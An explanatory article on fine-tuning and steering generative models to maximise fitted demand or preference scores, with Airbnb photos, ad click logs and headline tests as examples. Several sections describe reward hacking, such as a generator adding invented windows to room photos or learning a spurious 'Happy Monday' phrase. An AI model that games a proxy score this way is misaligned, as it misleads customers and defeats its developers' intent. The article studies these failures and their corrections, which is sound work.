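# Training Generative Models to Maximise Estimated Demand or Preference

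## What it means to train a generator against a fitted score

Generative models learn from large collections of images or text to produce new ones. Developers mostly train them to imitate that material and to follow written requests. Some researchers and firms now also train or steer them to raise a score that estimates how customers will respond to an output. The score is fitted to records of bookings, sales, clicks or ratings. Because it is only an estimate, a generator can raise the score without raising actual bookings or sales.

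Suppose a host who rents out a room on Airbnb wants a better photograph of it. An analyst measures features of the photos in thousands of listings and fits a regression, a formula that here predicts occupancy from several quantities, including those features. An image model then reworks the host's photo, and the analyst steers it towards versions with high predicted occupancy. Feng and Xie (2026) built a very similar system, the Utility-Aware Generator, in *Utility-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Product Image Generation*. Their regression uses 95,673 observations of Airbnb listings to predict the logarithm of occupancy, where occupancy is the share of days in a month on which a listing had a booking. They then steer the generator using two photo features, how unusual and how attractive a picture looks.

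### What the host wants and what the formula measures

The host's true objective is bookings by guests who then find that the room matches its picture. Misleading pictures cause problems of their own. Feng and Xie cite a report by Salsify, an e-commerce software company, in which 71% of shoppers had returned an item because the product content online was incorrect. The host cannot observe the true objective for a picture that is not yet online.

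The proxy score is the number the analyst can compute in advance, in this case the occupancy predicted for a given picture with everything else about the listing held fixed. The Airbnb regression accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in log occupancy. It includes price, guest rating, location and month as well as the photo features, so the photo's own contribution must be smaller than that.

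The generator is the image model, and it has no information about bookings except what training supplies. When its pictures start to score higher, the score alone does not show whether they have improved in ways that guests respond to or whether training has led the generator to pictures that the formula overrates.

Scores vary widely in how well they track the outcome. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, compared several scores with the likes that business accounts' tweets received, adjusted for each account's usual level. Five widely used image scores, some of them built from large sets of human preferences, barely correlated with likes (0.03 to 0.07). EngageNet, a model the researchers fitted directly to likes, reached 0.62, but this fell to 0.45 when they removed the company's name and the posting date from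 its inputs. Part of what such a model predicts therefore has little to do with the picture, which is the only thing a generator can change.

The same tweets include a case similar to the host's. A picture of a living room with a couch, a coffee table and a rug drew few likes, while a similar picture of a living room with large windows drew many. Khurana and colleagues attribute the difference to the windows and the light. One pair is weak evidence that windows matter, but if a fitted score did pick up that pattern, a generator trained on it could add a window to the picture of the host's room. Predicted occupancy would rise, and guests would find the real room darker than its picture.

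### Generators, fine-tuning and reward models

A text-to-image model takes a written description, called the prompt, and returns a picture. Many of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one can think of the model as a probability distribution over pictures, with some pictures likely and others nearly impossible. Similarly, a language model is a distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The host could use a language model to write the listing's description.

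Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that in ordinary fine-tuning, developers show the model new examples and keep the original training criterion. The analyst would collect photos of well-booked rooms and train the model to make more like them. Reward-based fine-tuning replaces that criterion with the score. The generator makes pictures, the formula scores each one, and training adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. Uehara and colleagues treat each noise-removing step as a decision, which lets them use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions followed by a numerical reward. Researchers in this field therefore write "reward" where an economist might write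 "predicted demand".

The host's score comes from a formula with a few coefficients that an analyst can read. In machine learning, the score more often comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on ratings, choices or clicks to output a single number for an image or text. EngageNet, for example, takes a picture with its context and predicts its likes on a scale from 0 to 100. A reward model can respond to features that nobody thought to list, but an analyst can't simply read off which features move its output. Training uses the score the same way in both cases.

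### The penalised objective

If training maximised only the score, the best generator would put all its probability on the highest-scoring picture, so every prompt for a bedroom would return the same bedroom. Developers therefore keep a copy of the generator from before optimisation, called the reference model, and penalise the generator being trained for moving away from it.

The usual measure of that distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a tuned model $p$ and a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ it is

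$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of how much more likely each output has become, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Say the reference model answers the host's prompt with a plain daylight picture nine times in ten and a glossy, magazine-style one the tenth time. A tuned model that produces each kind half the time has a KL divergence of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. One that produces only glossy pictures has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. A tuned model that sometimes made a kind of picture the reference model never makes would have an infinite one.

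The general objective puts the two parts together:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x)$ is the proxy score of output $x$ and the weight $\beta > 0$ sets how much distance from the reference model costs. One can find the solution by asking when no further shift of probability pays. Moving a little probability onto picture $x$ gains $r(x)$ and costs $\beta \ln (p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x))$, up to a constant that is the same for all pictures. At the optimum the net gain is equal everywhere, which gives

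$$p^{*}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

So each picture keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the glossy picture scores one point more than the plain one, its share rises from 10% to 23% at $\beta = 1$, to 86% at $\beta = 0.25$, and to more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. Any error in the score is in the exponent too, so if the formula modestly overrates glossy pictures, a small $\beta$ produces a generator that makes almost only glossy pictures. Uehara and colleagues give no general rule for choosing $\beta$ and say only that it depends on the task.

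The objective is still the standard starting point. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, and report that aggressive optimisation often reduces variety and moves the outputs away from the reference model. Nobody can directly calculate the KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished pictures, so training usually penalises the squared difference between the tuned and the reference model at each noise-removing step. With suitable weights, this penalty is an upper bound on the divergence. Passaro and colleagues object that it constrains the steps that produce the picture more than the picture itself. For the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant", a model tuned with the usual penalty gave less varied pictures across random starts than one with an added penalty on the outputs.

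The KL term measures how far the tuned model is from the reference model, but the host cares whether the image matches the room. If the reference model already tends to add windows to dark bedrooms, the KL term doesn't penalize the tuned model for doing the same.

### CLIP, a score for matching pictures to words

Many image systems also need a number for how well a picture fits its description. The most common source is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which Radford and colleagues published in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

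Training uses batches of $N$ pictures with their captions. For each caption, the encoders should give the right picture a higher similarity than the $N-1$ wrong ones, and the same goes for each picture and the captions. With $s(v,t)$ for the similarity of picture $v$ and text $t$, the probability that picture $v_i$ belongs to text $t$ is

$$\frac{\exp(s(v_i,t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s(v_k,t)/\tau)},$$

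where the temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens the differences. Training pushes this probability up for the true pairs. Feng and Xie point out that the expression is exactly a conditional logit, the formula economists use for a shopper who picks one of $N$ products according to their utility. Similarity sits where utility would sit, so there is an obvious place to add a demand term.

CLIP alone does not measure demand. It can measure whether the host's photo fits the words "a sunny bedroom with a double bed", but its score correlated at only 0.04 with likes in the comparison by Khurana and colleagues.

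### Where the practice comes from

Economists and marketers have long used fitted demand functions, formulas that predict purchases or bookings from the features of an offer. Marketing researchers extended them to images. Feng and Xie cite findings that interpretable features of Airbnb photos predict demand, that pre-launch product images improve forecasts of return rates, and that a host's smile in the profile photo increases bookings. Most of this work was meant to explain or forecast demand, and researchers only later used the fitted functions to generate new images.

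The best-known warning about such use also comes from economics. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target, began with a fitted demand function for money. In 1970, as Charles Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank of England published work he had done there that found a fairly stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending. Within a couple of years the function for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down, while the function for narrow money stayed stable. Goodhart saw much the same in other countries and put the observation in a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. He blames much of the British breakdown on banks behaving differently once they were free to compete. A generator can break a fitted relationship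 even if customers don't change, by producing pictures unlike those used to fit it. Later writers distinguish several such forms of the law.

Machine learning researchers came to the same practice because they had capable generators but no formula for what people wanted from them. They collected human judgements of outputs, fitted a reward model to those judgements, and trained the generators to score well on it. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) takes the penalised objective above from Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained language models to write summaries that people preferred.

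*Automated Alignment*, by Jansen, Heitmann and colleagues, brought the two lines of work together in advertising. It starts from the problem that a prompt describes what a picture should contain, such as a ketchup bottle, but not the effect it should have on a buyer. The team scraped 211,429 online ads, kept the 543 distinct ones that showed cars, and collected consumer ratings of ads on goals such as attention and interest. They then fine-tuned an open-source image model on the top-rated material to advertise an electric car, the Polestar 3. The resulting ads could outperform the brand's own on the survey measures that stand in for sales in advertisers' pre-tests.

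*Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to optimise images directly for predicted behaviour. The researchers sampled tweets from business accounts and kept 35,649 images from the accounts' best-liked tweets and 44,079 from their poorly liked ones. They trained a language model to link likes to a verbal description of an image's colours, tones, objects and object positions. To score a new picture from the image model Stable Diffusion, they used software to convert it into such a description. The reward was the sum of the probabilities that the language model gave to the words of that description together with a "high" label. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 242.5 to 254.9 on prompts from well-liked tweets and from 238.5 to 247.6 on prompts from poorly liked ones. On prompts from poorly liked tweets, the pictures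 also became less like real ones, as a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images rose from 43.0 to 49.5.

The researchers judged the result by the same reward they had trained on, so the gain shows that the optimisation worked but is very little evidence about actual likes. In 2023, ordinary fine-tuning on well-liked images lowered the reward, while reinforcement learning raised it. In their 2025 paper, which used EngageNet as the predictor, ordinary fine-tuning did best. It raised predicted likes by 9 to 11%, against 3 to 4% for reinforcement learning on EngageNet's own predictions. The data and the scoring model had both changed, so the reversal may have several causes. Because a fitted model did the scoring both times, an advertiser still could not tell from these results which method brings more likes.

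## Estimating demand or preference from behaviour

The two main ways to fit the score are to regress an outcome, such as occupancy, on measured attributes of the offer, and to train a neural network to predict which of two images or texts did better. Both methods learn from records of customer behaviour. Offers that did well usually differed from the rest in more than their pictures, so much of the work is separating the picture's effect from the effects of those other differences.

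### Regression on measured attributes

The host's analyst would arrange the data so that each row describes one listing in one month, and then fit something like

$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \gamma^{\top} z_{it} + \theta^{\top} a_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the occupancy of listing $i$ in month $t$, $a_{it}$ holds the photo attributes, such as brightness, and $z_{it}$ holds controls such as price and guest rating. The fixed effect $\alpha_i$ captures whatever stays the same about a listing, such as its street, and the fixed effect $\delta_t$ captures whatever affects all listings in a given month, such as the holiday season. The error term is $\varepsilon_{it}$. For a new picture $x$ of the same room, only the attributes change, so the proxy score is $\theta^{\top}a(x)$. Feng and Xie also add squared attributes, which let the score peak at a moderate value of an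 attribute.

A drawback of fixed effects is that, once every listing has its own constant, the analyst can estimate $\theta$ only from listings whose photos changed.

Airbnb sent professional photographers to hosts' homes free of charge and marked the resulting photos as verified. *What Makes a Good Image?* follows 7,423 properties over 16 months and estimates the photos' effect using difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. For example, if occupancy rose from 50% to 58% in homes that received verified photos, and from 50% to 53% in similar homes that didn't, the estimated effect would be five percentage points. In the real data, properties with verified photos had 8.98% higher occupancy than properties with the hosts' own photos. An earlier version of the work, in Zhang's *A Structural Analysis of Sharing Economy Leveraging Location and Image Analytics* (2019),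 puts the gain at about $3,500 in yearly revenue for an average property. Zhang also weighted the properties by how likely each was to get verified photos, to make the two groups more alike.

To find which properties of a photo matter, the study then measures 12 attributes that a person could recognise, covering composition, colour and how the main subject stands out from its background. Most correlate with demand in the direction expected from photography and marketing theory. In the dissertation, image quality explains 41% of the verified-photo effect, and the effect is no longer statistically significant once the regression includes the 12 attributes.

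The 8.98% figure is for replacing a host's whole set of photos with a photographer's, and the before-and-after comparison supports it. The study calls the link between any one attribute and demand a correlation. An image generator that uses the 12 coefficients to increase a single attribute therefore relies on the weaker of these two findings.

JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, has used a similar approach on a larger scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, used a vision-language model to extract 51 visual attributes from more than 550,000 online ad images. They discarded 14 as unstable, subjective or uninformative, then tested the remaining 37 against click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that lead to a click. They used analysis of variance to check whether images with different values of an attribute had different click rates, and a random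 forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate how much each attribute helped to predict clicks alongside the others. They kept 28 attributes, based on these tests and on judgements such as whether an editor could change the attribute. They also normalised click rates within each product, which works much like a fixed effect, since a popular product gets clicks whatever its picture looks like.

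Bookings bring two further difficulties that clicks mostly avoid. A flat already booked for the weekend can't be booked again, so the record understates how many people wanted it, a problem known as censored demand. Guests also choose from different sets of listings depending on when they search, because some are already booked. *Estimating and Exploiting the Impact of Photo Layout* handles both by replacing total bookings with pairwise comparisons drawn from the order in which customers booked. Two neural networks first classify each photo by quality and room type. The paper finds that the cover photo matters much more than the others, and that a high-quality picture of a bedroom makes the best cover.

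From these estimates, the study calculates that a listing would get 11.0% more bookings if it alone adopted the best layout. If all listings switched at once, each would gain two to five booked days a year, worth $500 to $1,100. The study includes this second calculation because a listing takes part of its gain from its neighbours. The host's score assumes that rival listings don't change, so it would mislead a platform that offered the same generator to every host.

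### Reward models trained on pairs

Pairwise comparison is also the usual basis of reward models. The underlying theory comes from economics. Suppose a shopper's liking for an option $x$ is a score $r(x)$ plus a random part, and that the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Then the shopper's choice follows the conditional logit, the same formula as in CLIP's training, with the score in place of the scaled similarity. With only two options it simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model,

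$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(r(x_1)-r(x_2))\big)} = \sigma\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big).$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit a reward model, developers collect pairs with a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$ and adjust the network to minimise the average of $-\ln \sigma(r(x_w)-r(x_l))$, where $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss is large when the network scores the loser well above the winner.

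The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so anything the two options share, such as the product and its price, cancels out. This is the main advantage of using pairs. The drawback is that adding a constant to all of one product's scores doesn't change the fit, so a picture of a kettle that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a picture of a chair that scores 2.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a preference model from click logs at JD.com, using pairs of ad images for the same product. Comparing images within a product removes differences in click rates between products, such as water bottles and office chairs. The commercial data cover a million products with 3.4 million images and a month of clicks. A public dataset adds 500,000 products with 1.2 million images, which ran for about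 ten days each.

The team kept a pair of images for training only if each image had been shown to shoppers at least 50 times and the two click rates differed by more than 1% in relative terms. For testing, the thresholds were 1,000 showings and 5%. This left 1.15 million training pairs and 1,528 test pairs from the commercial data, and 890,000 training pairs and 1,034 test pairs from the public data.

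The reward model starts from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, an open model that takes in both images and text. The researchers first trained it on 1.2 million e-commerce samples to describe products and backgrounds and to write product titles and background prompts. They then gave it the two images side by side, together with the product's title, category and other details. The model condenses these inputs into one vector, from which one output branch predicts which image had the higher click rate and another predicts both click rates. Training uses both branches, with half weight on the second, but only the first is used to choose between images after training. The first branch has the same logit form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares the images jointly instead of scoring each one separately.

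Adding the components one at a time showed how much each contributed on the commercial test pairs.

| Version of the reward model | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% |
| with e-commerce pre-training | 54.4% |
| with a dedicated classification branch | 56.4% |
| with the product caption | 57.3% |
| with further product information | 58.2% |
| with the click-rate branch | 58.6% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Both images in a pair show the same product, so the product text alone can't indicate which is better. It presumably improves accuracy by helping the model judge which background suits which product. The smallest differences in accuracy are uncertain, because 0.4 points is about six of the 1,528 test pairs, and the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.3 points.

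The full model got 56.2% of the public pairs right. General-purpose models prompted with the same pairs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to 50%, though these models date from 2024 or earlier and their successors may do better. The team also retrained two earlier click predictors on the same data, and these did only slightly better than the general-purpose models.

### How much a weak signal is worth

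Noisy labels are part of the weakness. Suppose one image has a true click rate of 5% and another 6%, which is a large difference in advertising. After 50 showings each, the expected numbers of clicks are 2.5 and 3, and if the actual counts differ, the better image is ahead only about 60% of the time. After 1,000 showings each, it is ahead about 85% of the time. The wrong image is therefore probably labelled the winner in many training pairs, and even a perfect judge of images would score well below 100% on the test pairs.

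An accuracy of 58.6% can be converted into a share of the possible gain in clicks over random choice. Suppose the better image of a pair earns $b$ clicks per thousand showings and the worse one earns $w$. Choosing at random earns $(b+w)/2$ on average. Choosing the image the reward model scores higher, which is the better one with probability $q$, earns $qb+(1-q)w$. The improvement is $(q-\tfrac12)(b-w)$, while always choosing the better image would improve by $\tfrac12(b-w)$. The model therefore achieves a share $2q-1$ of the possible gain, or 17% at an accuracy of 58.6% and 12% at 56.2%. The true share is higher if the model is right more often when the gap is large, which seems likely.

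A generator learns from many thousands of such choices, so the kind of mistakes the reward model makes matters. Random mistakes largely cancel, and the generator slowly improves. If the model has a consistent bias, say towards busy backgrounds, training pushes the generator the same way every time. Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Chen and colleagues measured higher real click rates after training a generator on their reward model, so a weak signal can still be useful. But JD.com's researchers later lost some confidence in it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite the accuracy of about 58% as their reason for learning from real clicks on published images, without a reward model.

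### Confounding

Owners of attractive homes tend to hire better photographers. If the analyst doesn't measure how attractive the homes are, the regression attributes the effect of their attractiveness on bookings to the photos. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the content and the outcome.

Suppose that making a photo one step brighter raises bookings by 1%, and that homes with photos one step brighter are also nicer in other ways that raise bookings by another 4%. A regression that omits niceness will estimate an effect of 5% per step. It will still forecast bookings quite well, because bright photos and nice homes go together in the data. But if a generator brightens a host's photo by three steps, the predicted increase is 15% and the actual increase is about 3%, because the home is no nicer than before. Good forecasts on historical data are therefore weak evidence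 that a score is safe to optimise.

Behavioural data on text can be confounded too. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb titles that contain the word "affordable". These titles may do well because the listings are cheap, and a model trained on them might then describe a luxury riverside property as affordable. Similarly, political headlines can draw more clicks at election time whatever their wording.

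Loghmani also planted a confounder. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions show the same weekly pattern, and their scores rise and fall with the number of views, so the cause is probably traffic rather than better writing. Loghmani put the phrase "Happy Monday!" in front of every Monday answer and trained a language model to prefer the higher-scoring answer of each pair. The untrained model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which copies the data, raised this to 13.7%, close to the one day in seven on which the phrase appeared. Training on preferences raised it to 21.2%. Preference training made the phrase more common than it was in the data because it was associated with higher scores, even though it does nothing for the reader.

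Differences between the people who respond can also confound the estimates. If a shop shows its glossiest ads mostly to its keenest customers, for example, those ads will seem more effective than they are. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat reward modelling as a causal problem, and one of their concerns is factors specific to individual users.

### Randomised tests

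The cleanest remedy is an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups over the same period. Because the groups differ only by chance, a reliable difference in outcome must come from the versions.

A/B test results can serve directly as training pairs. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes a system for email subject lines in which one group of users saw a line from a rule-based program and another saw one written by ChatGPT. The line with the higher click rate won, and the team trained a reward model on the winners. Changing the prompt without a reward model had improved engagement only up to a point. In "Causal Alignment" (2024), Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra also fine-tuned language models on A/B tests of email subject lines. According to Loghmani, the resulting lines got higher click rates than human-written lines.

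Headline A/B tests from the news site Upworthy illustrate how much randomisation adds. Loghmani trained one model on the full tests and a second on one randomly chosen headline from each test, to imitate an ordinary historical log. Both models ranked pairs of headlines from tests that neither had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained on the full tests scored 0.82 and the other 0.74. The gap overstates the harm from confounding, because the second model also had only about 26% of the training data.

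The second model had a more awkward problem with overfitting. Developers control overfitting with a penalty on large weights, and they normally choose its strength by checking predictions on held-back data. The best strength was 18,000 on held-back historical data but 50,000 on real A/B tests. At the lower setting, the model's predictions followed the months in which clicks had been high. A firm with only historical data can't detect this, because the data it checks against contain the same monthly pattern.

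A/B tests are slow and use up traffic, so firms would like a model to predict what readers will click on. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tested this on the Upworthy headlines by asking GPT-4o-mini how often a typical user would click on each one. The predictions were biased as well as noisy, so averaging more of them doesn't remove all the error. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) found that even the best fine-tuned model it tested could not match experiments. Its method uses the model's predictions as the starting point for a live test, which then moves traffic to whatever real readers prefer. In simulations on a large set of past A/B tests, this combination beat both standard A/B tests and live learning without the predictions.

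### Causal corrections

Two groups of methods try to get more out of imperfect data. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with texts that each come with one numerical outcome and no rival. Their causal preference optimisation rests on a standard way of reweighting data. If a randomised study showed text $x$ with probability $p_0(x)$, and a new generator would produce it with probability $p(x)$, then the average outcome under the new generator is

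$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[y] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\,y\right].$$

A developer can therefore train the generator to raise the weighted average of outcomes from real readers. But if the study showed a text one time in a hundred and the generator would write it half the time, each of its readers counts fifty times, so a few lucky responses can dominate the estimate. The estimate also leaves out texts that the study never showed.

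A second version, which Lin and colleagues call doubly robust, adds a fitted outcome model $\hat g$ and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\hat g(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\big(y-\hat g(x)\big)\right].$$

When $\hat g$ is accurate, the corrections are small and the estimate is steady. The randomised data still correct $\hat g$ on average if it is wrong, perhaps because it learned from confounded records. Lin and colleagues tested that case and report that the method still worked. The method does need some randomised data.

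Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, is for firms that have no experimental data. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the content's effect and the confounders' effects. It estimates the confounders' effects, subtracts them, and trains the reward model on the rest. For the Airbnb titles, that would mean estimating how price affects reservations and removing that effect from every listing's record before judging which titles did well. Loghmani estimates the confounders' effects using an instrumental variable, something that shifts the confounder but has no other link to the outcome.

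Real data couldn't be used to test whether this works. Monthly swings in Upworthy's clicks might reflect the news or new editors who wrote better headlines, and subtracting the swings would be a mistake if the editors caused them. Loghmani therefore simulated the outcome. Starting from real sports articles, the simulation scored each headline by how positive it sounded, then added a bonus for the popularity of the team it mentioned, with East Coast teams the most popular. A good method should produce positive headlines and ignore the teams. In one scenario popularity was unrelated to sentiment, and in the other it fell as sentiment rose because sad news drew larger audiences. The table gives the results on 3,000 articles.

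| Reward used in training | Sentiment, unrelated popularity | Sentiment, linked popularity | East Coast mentions, unrelated | East Coast mentions, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.450 | 0.450 | 696 | 696 |
| True sentiment with noise | 0.881 | 0.881 | 466 | 466 |
| Observed outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 | 1,190 | 1,119 |
| Observed outcome, popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 | 499 | 808 |
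| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 | 531 | 490 |

The failure in the linked scenario follows from the simulation's parameters. One unit of sentiment adds 1 to the outcome directly but lowers popularity by 10.5, and each unit of popularity adds 0.1 to the outcome. The net effect of sentiment on the observed outcome is $1 - 1.05 = -0.05$, so a model trained only on the outcome is not rewarded for writing positive headlines. Giving the reward model each team's popularity as an input, the usual way to control for a confounder, barely helped, probably because popularity and sentiment were so closely correlated that the model could hardly separate their effects. DeconfoundLM recovered most of the performance achieved with the true reward. But the simulation had exactly the additive form that the method assumes, and the confounder was known and measured. With real listings, the analyst would first have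 to identify every relevant confounder and find a valid instrument for it.

### What the records leave out

None of these corrections can account for an attribute that nobody recorded. The Airbnb regressions describe the picture and the listing's public details, but they have no variable for whether the window in the photo exists. As long as most hosts post genuine photos, the data contain too few invented windows for a model to learn a penalty for them. A neural reward model doesn't need a list of attributes in advance, but it too learns only from the pictures and outcomes in its training data.

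Some outcomes also arrive too late for click records to capture. JD.com's own records cover one month and stop at the click, so a picture still gets credit when the shopper later returns the product. For room rentals, the delayed harm comes mainly through reviews. Zhang's *Do Lower-quality Images Lead to Greater Demand on AirBnB?* reports that only 30% of hosts took up Airbnb's offer of free professional photography. Zhang's explanation is that very good photos raise expectations that some homes and hosts can't meet, so disappointed guests leave bad reviews or none, and future bookings suffer. Using a model estimated on a year of data from 2,421 New York properties, Zhang also finds that guests who pay more attention to photos tend to care more about reviews.

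Zhang then simulated two policies for new listings that start with poor photos. Free high-quality photos produced more demand for the first four periods. After that, free medium-quality photos did better, with a long-run gain of 12.9%, compared with 6.0% for high-quality photos. Letting hosts choose between the two gave 14.0%. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how guests and hosts behave. If they are roughly right, a demand function fitted to the first few months of bookings would give high-quality photos the highest score, even though they serve the average host worse in the long run.

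## How the score changes what the generator makes

Some methods of applying a fitted score to a generator leave the model unchanged and use the score to pick or adjust individual pictures. Others change the model's parameters, which affects every picture it makes afterwards. The methods also differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how far they can push the output towards high scores and away from what the reference model would have made.

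### Picking the best of several pictures

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The host's analyst generates, say, 16 versions of the room with the image model, computes the predicted occupancy of each and keeps the version with the highest.

The pressure this applies has an exact limit. For picture $x$ to win, one of the $N$ draws must produce it and the other $N-1$ must score lower. If $F(x)$ is the share of the reference model's pictures that score lower than $x$, and no two pictures tie, the winning pictures have the distribution

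$$p_N(x) = N\,F(x)^{N-1}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Since $F(x)$ is at most 1, no picture becomes more than $N$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, whatever the score measures. That is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.62 for 100.

Suppose the model adds a large window to one picture in 100, and the formula scores those pictures above all others. An analyst who generates 16 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N) gets an invented window about 15% of the time. With 100 candidates, this rises to about 63%. In *MIRA*, a paper on image models that exploit their scores, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) rate best-of-N as harder to exploit than methods that search for a high score. They also call it inefficient when good pictures are rare, because most of the samples are wasted.

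### Adjusting the starting noise

Instead of drawing more pictures at random, the analyst can improve a single one. A diffusion model turns starting noise $z$ into a picture $x(z)$. If the score is differentiable, so that software can calculate its slope with respect to the picture, the same software can trace that slope back through the denoising steps to the noise. The analyst then moves the noise a little in the direction that raises the score, generates the picture again and repeats:

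$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \lambda\,\nabla_z\, r\big(x(z_k)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the work starts afresh for each picture. Zhai and colleagues ran 50 rounds per picture with 100 denoising steps in each, so a single picture took 5,000 steps.

That is about as many generations as best-of-50 would need, but the limit on best-of-N does not apply. The search can reach noise that random draws would almost never produce, so it can generate pictures unlike any that the reward model learned from. Zhai and colleagues prove that penalising large changes to the noise isn't enough to prevent this, because two starting points that are close together can still lead to very different pictures.

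In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a half-finished picture. At each denoising step, they add the slope of that prediction to the generator's output to steer the picture as it forms.

### Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. An early version for diffusion models was DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, presents as a sequence of decisions with a reward only at the end. Each denoising step is a random draw around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate, although the probability of a finished picture is not. Write $x_T$ for the starting noise and $x_0$ for the finished picture. The basic update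 follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\right],$$

which means that training makes the steps behind high-scoring pictures more likely, in proportion to the score.

Another method treats the generated pictures as new training examples and gives high-scoring ones more weight. DDPO reached higher rewards than this method in Black's comparison, which Black attributes to two layers of approximation in the weighting. DDPO also needs only a number for each picture, so it could be tested with rewards such as the file size of the saved image, which has no usable slope. The host's analyst could therefore measure photo attributes with any software.

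Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use flow matching. They learn a direction of travel from noise to picture and follow it without adding randomness. Reinforcement learning needs randomness because it works by comparing different choices made from the same position. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise at each step and corrects the direction of travel so that the partly finished pictures have the same distribution as they would without the added noise.

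1. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The score rates each finished picture.
3. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the picture's advantage.
4. An update makes the denoising steps of pictures with a positive advantage more likely, and those of the others less likely. The objective includes a KL penalty, and it stops rewarding a change in a step's probability beyond a set fraction.

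If four versions of the host's room have predicted occupancies of 50%, 52%, 52% and 54%, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The advantages would be the same if the predictions were 51.9%, 52%, 52% and 52.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points affects training as much as a difference of two points. With a weak demand model, many groups will contain only tiny differences, and the generator learns from those groups too.

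Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times faster. When they added too little noise, the score rose slowly, and when they added too much, the pictures degraded until training failed. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. By October 2026 the procedure was common enough that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presented it as a generic algorithm.

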